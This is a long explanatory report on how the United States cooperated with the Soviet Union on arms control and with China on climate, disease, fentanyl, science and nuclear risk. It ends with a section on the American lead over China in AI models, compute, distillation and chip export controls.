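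The United States was among the main sponsors of the Montreal Protocol. To bring the Soviet Union in, negotiators let it count the output of factories already included in its five-year plan. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside the treaty, so those countries stood to lose trade. Neither superpower could gain a military advantage from a larger share of refrigerants, and their rivalry played little part in the talks. The protocol shows that rivals can join a broad treaty without making a special deal with each other.

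### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The United States announced in November 1969 that it was giving up biological weapons, and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Its draft included on-site inspection and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators took out both. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

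At the end of 1971, while the convention was taking shape, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 facilities, some under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some factories could make thousands of tonnes of agents within a year if a major war approached. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the number of people involved at 65,000. In those same years the Soviet Union was giving away most of the world's smallpox vaccine, so Western governments could infer little about Soviet conduct on one problem from its good faith on another.

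Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in late 1989, when the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain. Gorbachev denied everything to George Bush and Margaret Thatcher, but Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014.

It is uncertain why Moscow secretly continued its biological weapons programme. Until mid-1971, American intelligence used a double agent to feed the Soviets false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that this may have reinforced an existing Soviet suspicion. Leitenberg interviewed former officials and concluded that it made no difference to the decision. If the suspicion did matter,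 the case looks like Jervis's security dilemma, with one side arming against a threat that did not exist. If not, the Soviet Union took an advantage that other countries could not detect.

### What separated the successes from the failure

Four conditions might explain which agreements the United States and the Soviet Union reached: a harm that threatened both sides, terms that each could check, little effect on the balance of power, and a recent crisis.

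| Agreement | Harm to both | Means of checking | Effect on the balance of power | Recent crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox campaign | Imported disease | Hardly needed | None | None |
| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout | Monitoring from outside | Small | Cuba, 1962 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Collisions, accidental war | Crews on the spot | None | Clashes of the late 1960s |
| SALT I and ABM, 1972 | Cost, nuclear war | Satellites | Large, but meant to keep it stable | None |
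| INF, 1987 | Nuclear war in Europe | Inspectors | Moderate | War scare of 1983 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone loss | Reported production and trade | None | Ozone hole, 1985 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Deliberate epidemics | None | Small | None |

The two governments faced a shared harm in every row, including the last, so that can explain why they negotiated but not why they kept their word. A shared harm didn't guarantee prompt action either, since smallpox was no less dangerous in 1958 than in 1965, when Washington finally agreed to help.

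The ability to check compliance explains more. The Soviet Union also broke the 1972 ABM Treaty, by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. An American satellite spotted it in July 1983, about four years before it was due to operate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Washington refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic arms until Moscow dismantled the radar, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. The Soviet Union could not hide a radar ten storeys high, but it hid the scale of its biological weapons programme, which violated another 1972 treaty, until the director of an institute defected.

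Even inspections might not have saved the Biological Weapons Convention, because equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a civilian institute can hide a military one. Verification matters when a country can gain by cheating, so not every agreement needed close checking. Nobody stood to gain, for example, by secretly failing to vaccinate people.

None of the successful arms agreements threatened either side's ability to retaliate, so a government that discovered it had been cheated would still have time to respond. An agreement's effect on the balance of power is not a very reliable guide to whether it succeeded. The treaty banning biological weapons failed even though it hardly affected the balance, since both countries had nuclear arms. The ABM Treaty was central to the balance and lasted thirty years.

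Crises seem to have mainly affected timing. The Cuban missile crisis probably hastened the test ban, but SALT I came a decade later. Crises could also destroy agreements. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the follow-up treaty, SALT II, and the treaty never took effect. None of these conditions amounts to a law, since there are only seven cases and they were chosen partly because they are famous. Most weapons of the period never came under any agreement.

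### Did the agreements change anything?

Even if the two sides kept most of their promises, those promises may not have mattered. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states generally comply with treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore be a sign that the treaties had modest aims.

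SALT I fits this criticism fairly well. The United States had not added to its missile launchers since 1967, and it continued with the warheads it cared about. The Soviet Union gave up more, because it had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, though it might have slowed down anyway. The test ban also left both countries free to test underground, and both did so many times.

The criticism is wrong about the INF Treaty. Ronald Reagan said at the signing that, unlike earlier treaties, it "didn't simply codify the status quo", and it led to the destruction of 2,692 working missiles. The ABM Treaty also restrained officials who wanted to develop missile defences in space. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan's lawyers strained in the 1980s to reinterpret the treaty so that the Pentagon could do so, which would have been unnecessary if it had only described existing American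 policy.

One advantage of shallow agreements is that they tend to last. By contrast, the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty, and the last treaty limiting the two strategic arsenals expired in February 2026. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper et al., 2026) points out that the two countries now have no nuclear arms control between them for the first time since 1972, but finds that narrower agreements to give notice of missile launches have proved durable.

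### A rival that also trades

American trade with the Soviet Union rarely exceeded a few billion dollars a year, a small fraction of American trade with China today. The larger trade with China could make agreement easier, because each government can punish a broken promise with tariffs or export controls, without threatening war, and many firms on both sides would lose if relations broke down. It could also make agreement harder. The Cold War rivals could limit missiles without affecting their civilian economies, whereas a limit on advanced chips would affect some of the most valuable companies in the world, and inspectors would see commercial secrets as well as military ones.

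The US–Soviet and US–China rivalries differ in their nuclear balance as well as in trade. SALT I came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles, so both sides could accept a freeze. China's nuclear arsenal is still much smaller than America's, so a freeze at present levels would appeal less to Beijing.

In 2012, Pedrozo argued against copying the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea with China. Some of his reasons are out of date, notably his view that the Chinese navy was too weak to treat as an equal, but others still apply. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted their warships to sail freely near other countries' coasts, while China objects to American military surveys within 200 nautical miles of its own coast. Pedrozo also found that most Chinese harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies, and an agreement between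 the two navies would not cover those agencies' vessels.

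## How have the United States and China worked together on climate, disease and other shared problems?

The United States and China have cooperated on shared problems since January 1979, when Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement four weeks after their countries opened diplomatic relations. For most of the next three decades, neither government saw the other as its chief rival, so the years since about 2010 are a better test of whether the two can cooperate while competing.

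### Climate

In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. UN talks had been stuck for years on a division between rich countries, which had to make cuts, and developing countries, which did not. China weakened that division by setting a target alongside the United States. In December 2015 negotiators in Paris adopted the announcement's formula tying each country's duties to its "national circumstances". Under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target and nobody can enforce it, which suited both governments.

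China will probably keep its 2014 promise. The International Energy Agency expects China's energy-related emissions to peak before 2030 and then fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). The United States missed its own target, with emissions down only about a fifth by 2024. It has also left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, Joe Biden reversed it in February 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

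Under Biden, the two countries issued a joint declaration at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021. China suspended climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It resumed them that November, when Biden and Xi met in Bali. A year later the two governments published the Sunnylands statement, named after the Californian estate where their envoys had met. In it, both governments backed a tripling of the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, which nearly all governments endorsed a few weeks later at the UN climate conference in Dubai. They also said that their next national targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, including methane.

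China kept that last promise even after the United States had abandoned its own target. In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its net emissions of all greenhouse gases by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. Many analysts thought the target too weak, and China can make it easier to meet by letting emissions peak at a higher level. The Sunnylands talks seem to have influenced what the target covers more than how large it is.

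By late 2026 the two governments had almost stopped working together on climate. Xi did not raise it at the Washington summit in September, where the most specific pledge was that China would buy 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028. That is roughly 2 per cent of China's annual coal imports, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 1 October 2026* (2026). AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026) quotes China's environment minister as saying in June that the UN talks would not slow down "because of the absence of individual countries". In November the annual UN conference, COP31, ended without a formal pact. The American absence was at most part of the reason, because governments had disagreed early on about climate finance.

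### Disease

SARS, a respiratory disease that emerged in southern China in late 2002, killed nearly 800 people. Chinese officials hid the outbreak for months, and the embarrassment led China to accept more foreign help. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stationed staff in Beijing and trained Chinese epidemiologists. When a new bird flu, H7N9, began infecting people in 2013, Chinese scientists quickly published its genetic sequence and sent samples to the US CDC. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2014 to 2016, both countries sent laboratories and medical staff, and they later supported the creation of Africa CDC, the continent's disease-control agency.

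Cooperation on disease had weakened before COVID-19 appeared. The first Trump administration cut the American CDC's staff in China by about two-thirds, which left fewer people in Beijing to ask Chinese colleagues about the outbreak. In January 2020 Trump praised Xi for his openness, but within two months he was calling the disease the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army brought it to Wuhan. China later refused to cooperate with a second WHO study of the virus's origins. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had run a secret social media campaign in the Philippines to discredit Chinese vaccines when Filipinos could get few others.

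Trump accused the WHO of deferring to China and began withdrawing from it in July 2020. Biden stopped the withdrawal, Trump restarted it on his first day back in office, and the United States left in January 2026. Meanwhile, the remaining members negotiated a Pandemic Agreement and approved it in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge guard against future pandemics* (2025).

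The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. Countries can sign it only after they adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed from them, and it then needs 60 ratifications, as IISD's *WHO member States adopt pandemic agreement* explains. WHO members missed the original May 2026 deadline for the annex and now aim to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Better relations between Washington and Beijing would not settle the main dispute, which is between poorer countries that want a guaranteed share of vaccines and richer ones with large drug companies.

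The United States has also hardened its position at the United Nations. In October 2026 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how much has changed since 2014. Health workers had confirmed more than 7,000 cases by mid-September 2026 (Zhao, 2026, *Chinese medical experts share frontline experience in tackling Africa’s second-largest Ebola outbreak*). China has sent three medical teams, and *Chinese team arrives in DR Congo to help fight Ebola* (Nyabiage, 2026) described the first as "filling US void". China's contribution is still small. Its direct support for Africa's response had reached $4.5 million by July (*Africa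 CDC commends China for support in Ebola response*, 2026).

### Fentanyl

In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control all fentanyl-like drugs as a single class, so that chemists could not escape the law by slightly altering a molecule. The rule took effect in May 2019, in the middle of a trade war. Direct shipments of fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply, but Chinese firms kept selling precursors, the chemicals Mexican gangs use to make the drug.

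China suspended cooperation with the United States on illegal drugs in August 2022, along with the climate talks, and resumed it only in November 2023. As part of the deal, the United States removed a Chinese police laboratory from its export blacklist. After the Busan truce of October 2025, China began requiring permits to export 13 drug-making chemicals to North America. It added three more in May 2026 and two in September, days before Xi arrived in Washington, according to *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S.* (Associated Press, 2026).

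The US government credits tariffs for China's help with fentanyl, and the timing of that help in late 2025 is consistent with this. But the Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariff in February 2026, and China tightened its controls on precursor chemicals twice after that. Beijing may have wanted to offer Trump a concession at each summit, or to discourage him from finding a new legal basis for the tariff. China could also offer these controls with little economic loss, because precursors are a tiny part of its chemical exports.

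Police cooperation has also produced arrests. In August 2026, Chinese police detained 21 suspects in a joint case with the FBI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Cases can take years. Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that a Wuhan court sentenced a father and son that month, after they came to light through an American tip in 2023. American overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, but nobody has established how much of that decline was due to China.

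### Science and space

One of the most useful results of US–China scientific cooperation came from a 1990s trial that followed about 250,000 Chinese women. American and Chinese researchers found that folic acid pills taken around the start of pregnancy prevented most spinal defects in babies in regions where the defects were common. The trial needed American money and expertise, and a large Chinese population with a high rate of these defects.

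The United States and China used to renew their 1979 science agreement about every five years with little argument. In 2023 members of Congress objected that it helped China acquire technology with military uses, and the Biden administration extended it for only six months at a time. It lapsed in August 2024. In December, five weeks before Biden left office, the two governments renewed it until August 2029, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. The agreement covers only work between government agencies, so universities could have continued to collaborate even if it had not been renewed.

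The two countries have cooperated less in space. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in the annual American budget, has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China unless it consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that no sensitive technology will leak. Its author, Congressman Frank Wolf, chaired the committee that controlled NASA's budget and objected to China's spying and its human rights record. China completed its own space station in 2022, so if Wolf hoped to slow the Chinese programme, he probably failed.

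Some contact continues where avoiding it would be dangerous or wasteful. NASA and its Chinese counterpart have exchanged data on the orbits of their Mars probes. In 2025 the Chinese agency warned NASA that two satellites might collide and offered to move its own. A NASA official said this was the first time China had contacted NASA in this way.

### Nuclear arms

China has long refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons until the United States and Russia make deep cuts to theirs. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that the Stockholm research institute SIPRI puts the Chinese arsenal at 620 warheads, about 50% more than in 2023. The American stockpile is roughly six times as large. Washington fears that limits agreed with Russia alone would leave China free to catch up.

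American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The last US–Russian treaty on nuclear arms, New START, expired in February 2026. Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new agreement that would include China.

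The Chinese position has since softened a little. On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) records. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi did not repeat the usual demand for American and Russian cuts. But he may not have dropped it. Trump told Fox News the same morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to the Chinese build-up.

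In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the promised dialogue "useful but woefully insufficient". He notes that the United States, Russia and China have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results, and that no negotiations on limits have begun. A US accusation that China conducted a small nuclear explosion in June 2020 may also hinder the dialogue. American and Chinese officials have discussed the accusation quietly, but the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that Chinese officials denied having proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories. The only other recent agreement in this field is a narrower 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

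### Taiwan as a condition for cooperation

On 5 August 2022, China responded to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by cancelling three sets of military meetings. It also suspended cooperation with the United States in five areas unrelated to Taiwan: climate, drugs, cross-border crime, criminal justice and the return of illegal migrants.

American officials under Biden wanted to keep climate separate from the rest of the relationship, because a warmer planet would harm both countries regardless of their other disputes. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, rejected this idea in 2021, telling the American envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation was an oasis that would dry up if the land around it was a desert. The Chinese argument has some logic, because if Beijing will cooperate on anything that serves a common interest, it has no peaceful way to penalize Washington for ignoring what China considers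 most important.

China seems to choose which talks to suspend according to how much the United States wants them. Biden cared a great deal about both climate and fentanyl. Under Trump, suspending climate talks would achieve nothing, while fentanyl controls give Beijing something to bargain with. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan. China imposed sanctions on American defence firms and held military exercises, but Chinese and American drug officials still met as planned two months later.

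Governments can also link issues to offer an inducement. William Reinsch notes in a CSIS commentary that Trump admitted discussing a pending arms sale to Taiwan with Xi in May 2026, which American presidents since Ronald Reagan had promised not to do. In Shenzhen, Xi praised the two countries' work on drugs, migrants and online fraud and urged Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, according to Xinhua. Taiwan's government therefore has reason to worry about what Washington might concede for good relations with Beijing.

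### Does cooperation follow tension or elections?

If tension decides whether the two countries cooperate, most breakdowns should come when relations are bad and most agreements when they are good. If domestic politics matters more, changes should follow elections and pressure from Congress. The main cases are these:

| Issue | State of relations | Outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space, 2011 | Fairly good | US law bars most cooperation | Distrust in Congress |
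| Climate, 2014–16 | Mixed | Joint targets, Paris Agreement | Obama's priorities; smog in Chinese cities |
| Ebola, 2014–16 | Mixed | Both send help and share work | Common threat; ties built after SARS |
| Climate, 2017 | Good | US announces exit from Paris | New president |
| Fentanyl, 2019 | Trade war | China controls the whole class | American pressure; low cost to China |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Trade truce, then hostility | Cooperation collapses | Secrecy and mutual blame |
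| Climate, 2021 | Bad | Glasgow declaration | New president |
| Climate and drugs, 2022 | Crisis | China suspends talks | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan |
| Climate and drugs, 2023 | Improving | Sunnylands statement; drug work resumes | Both leaders wanted a successful summit |
| Nuclear arms, 2024 | Fairly stable | China ends talks | Arms sales to Taiwan |
| Science, 2024 | Tense | Narrower agreement | Fear of losing technology |
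| Climate and health, 2025–26 | Tariff war, then truce | US leaves Paris and the WHO | New president |
| Fentanyl, 2025–26 | Tariff war, then truce | Permits for 18 chemicals | Tariffs; summits |
| Nuclear arms, 2026 | Good | Promise of a dialogue | Trump's interest; Chinese wish for equal status |

Tension alone is a poor predictor of whether the two countries will cooperate. Of the six breakdowns in the table, American domestic politics caused three, disputes over Taiwan two, and COVID-19 one. Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement two months after a friendly meeting with Xi in Florida, while China tightened its fentanyl laws during a trade war. Relations in late 2026 are probably the best for a decade, yet the two governments do less together on climate and disease than they did in 2021 and 2023, when relations were bitter.

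American decisions on climate and health have largely depended on who was president. Changes of leader explain little about China's decisions, because Xi has been in power since 2012 and most Chinese suspensions of cooperation followed American actions on Taiwan. American withdrawals have also lasted longer. China's suspension of climate talks ended after about a hundred days, whereas an American president who rejects climate policy can stay in office for four years. Chinese officials considering a difficult concession have to take into account that the next American president may abandon whatever the United States offered in return.

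These fourteen cases can't settle the matter. They are a selection, and two people might disagree about when relations were "mixed". Elections change both policy and the level of tension, and COVID-19 was as much a cause of bad relations as a result of them.

Statistical studies offer only indirect evidence on this question. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman used records of events over several decades to measure how the United States, the Soviet Union and China treated one another. They found a good deal of reciprocity, and friendly acts tended to bring friendly replies. This supports the view that the general state of relations matters, but their data mostly concern diplomacy and conflict and end before the present rivalry.

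Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll (2015) found that countries' votes at the United Nations shifted more after a change of leader if the new leader depended on different groups of supporters, though this effect was smaller in democracies. The United States is a democracy, but its policy on the Paris climate agreement has followed the general pattern, reversing every time the presidency has changed parties since 2016.

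In a third study, Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) found that after the US government began investigating researchers' foreign ties in 2018, American life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere. Here political suspicion harmed cooperation even though the science agreement was still in force.

### When competition supplies a public good

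Countries can sometimes reduce a shared harm without an agreement. Lower emissions are a public good, meaning everyone benefits from them, including people who did not pay for them. Chinese firms supply more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels, and by competing for customers they have made it much cheaper for other countries to cut emissions. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 29 October 2026* (2026) estimates that China's exports of clean technology in 2026 will reduce emissions in the rest of the world by 2 per cent.

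Solar panels became cheap largely because manufacturers learned from making so many. For several decades, the price has fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time total production to date has doubled. A tenfold increase in that total, or about 3.3 doublings, cuts the price to about 48 per cent of what it was (0.8^3.3). Each government that subsidised its own industry therefore also helped lower prices for buyers abroad.

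Rivalry between the United States and China explains only part of the fall in clean-energy technology prices. Much of the fall came before 2017, in a period when German subsidies created demand and Chinese firms competed mainly with one another. The rivalry's clearest effect was on American policy. Biden won support for large subsidies in 2022 partly by arguing that the United States must not leave clean-energy industries to China, but Congress cut many of the subsidies in 2025.

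Rivalry also gives governments reasons to refuse cheap Chinese clean-energy goods. The United States placed a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024. In September 2026 the European Union asked China to limit its hybrid car exports voluntarily, Carbon Brief reports. A country that shuts out Chinese products to protect its own factories may have good reasons, including the fear of depending on a rival for its power supply, but its emissions will usually fall more slowly.

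Competition helps with climate change because firms can make money by selling products that reduce emissions, but it does much less to close coal plants that are already running. It also would not have given governments a reason to share virus samples or limit warheads, since a country may gain by holding back while others act. Those problems still require some form of agreement.

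## How large is the American lead in AI, and what wears it down?

How much either government would concede in an AI agreement depends partly on who is ahead and by how much. In September 2026 Western experts generally put the best American models about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, according to Volz and Metz's *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (2026). Individual estimates vary. The writer Dan Wang gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives three to twelve months in *Red Lines*, which the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks.

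### Why the estimates differ

Most estimates measure the lead as the number of months since an American company first had a model as good as China's best model today. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, China has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Epoch AI has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone with the hardware to run. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed by four months, or 8 points on the index. This is roughly a comparison of China with the United States, because no Western open-weight model matches the best Chinese ones, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026).

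Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that average rate, a gap of 8 points would represent about seven months of progress, rather than four. The two figures can differ because progress comes in jumps. An open model may match a four-month-old closed model even though a big recent release has pushed the top score well above both. Many scores on the index also have a margin of error of about three points, equivalent to two or three months of progress, so a lag of four months may not differ from one of six.

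The US government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff tested a Chinese model released on 16 June. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. In hacking skills it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. But the gap varied greatly from test to test:

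| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Mythos Preview (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Turning a known flaw into an attack | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

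All three models score above 90 per cent on the first two tests, which leaves little room for a gap. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps it private, so developers can't have trained their models on its questions. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, so its results call for some caution, but its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has reached similar conclusions. NDTV reports that a UK AISI study found the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

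The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and how it compares with American models depends heavily on the test. It tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking based on users' votes, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, it beat Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In the tests reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the strongest American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and K3 in none. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that it was about six months behind overall and thinks its benchmark scores overstate its ability.

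Some analysts express the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent by October. These percentages do not show how many months China is behind. A model that scores 95 per cent on a test is about 3 per cent behind one that scores 98, but it makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

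Outsiders also can't test every model. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench is about half of GPT-5.5's but little more than a third of Mythos Preview's. A LessWrong comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, estimates that in spring 2026 the gap was under two months between released models, and about six months counting Mythos, which Anthropic already had in February. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but the comment assumes that they release them within weeks of finishing them. If that is right, the true American lead is longer than the published estimates, and only the companies know by how much.

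### Compute, money, research and use

The American lead is largest in compute. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much as China. Many writers still quote an American share of 74 per cent of the world total, which Just Security traces to a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025. American companies have also spent hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier AI, according to DW, while Chinese companies have relied on cheaper hardware. Stanford University's AI Index put American private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion, nearly twelve times China's, though that comparison excludes Chinese state funding.

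The two countries are closer in research. China produced about 23 per cent of the world's AI papers in 2023, more than any other country, but American institutions produced more of the hundred most cited papers.

Chinese companies compete most strongly on price. *Red Lines* found their models up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones. A firm that tracks how businesses use AI, quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026), found that Chinese models handled about 75 per cent of engineering tasks reasonably well, at a fifth of the cost. A company choosing a model for routine work may therefore not care who leads at the frontier, and a country can win many users while six months behind.

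### How followers catch up

A follower has the advantage of knowing what works. In 2017 Google researchers published the method, called attention, that lets a language model relate each piece of text to all the others. Every large language model now uses it. Chinese developers later found ways to do it with about a tenth of the calculation, an analyst told Osmonbekov. Chinese developers also publish many of their improvements, so American companies can use them. It is hard to say how many months of progress either side gains this way.

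Developers who are behind can build on open-weight models instead of paying to train their own from scratch. In 2023 some Chinese developers built on the American company Meta's Llama models. Some American developers now build on Chinese models too. NPR (2026) reports that the San Francisco company Anysphere has acknowledged basing a version of Cursor, its popular coding tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

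Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, had extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

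Billions of tokens is a small amount by industry standards. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, and 15 billion would be about 0.1 per cent of that. But good worked answers can improve a model a lot. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to make much smaller models far better at mathematics. Distillation probably helps most in the last stage of training, when developers refine what a model can already do. That would fit Mowshowitz's view that K3 is closer to the American frontier in this stage than in the earlier, more expensive one.

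A company can distil only models it can access, so distillation alone is unlikely to put it ahead. But distillation is difficult to stop. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NPR that finding the culprits among millions of ordinary customers would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

Staff who move between companies and countries take knowledge with them, and at present this movement seems to favour the United States. Wang says many Chinese researchers move there for higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. China needs returning staff less than it once did. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked abroad.

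Theft is the hardest channel to measure because successful thieves go unnoticed. Mahmood told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods to steal American AI. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. But no public evidence shows how much time such thefts have saved Chinese developers.

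### American chip controls since 2022

The United States can do little to stop ideas from spreading, so it has concentrated on hardware. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and many of the tools for making them. The limits depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with one another, so Nvidia sold China chips with slower connections, which DeepSeek used to train V3. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to cover those chips, and Nvidia designed a much weaker one, the H20. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, and in December 2024 BIS extended its controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

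Donald Trump's policy has been less consistent. In January 2025, days before he took office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. Trump's officials stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, announced in May that they would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and allowed H20 sales again in July. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, on condition that the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. By the government's own measure, the H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20. BIS began considering licences for it in January 2026, but Beijing held up the purchases.

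Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting chips that they were not allowed to buy, as long as the chips stayed outside China (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). In November 2026, BIS announced a rule on remote access to AI chips, which it calls "super intelligence" chips (BIS 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit.

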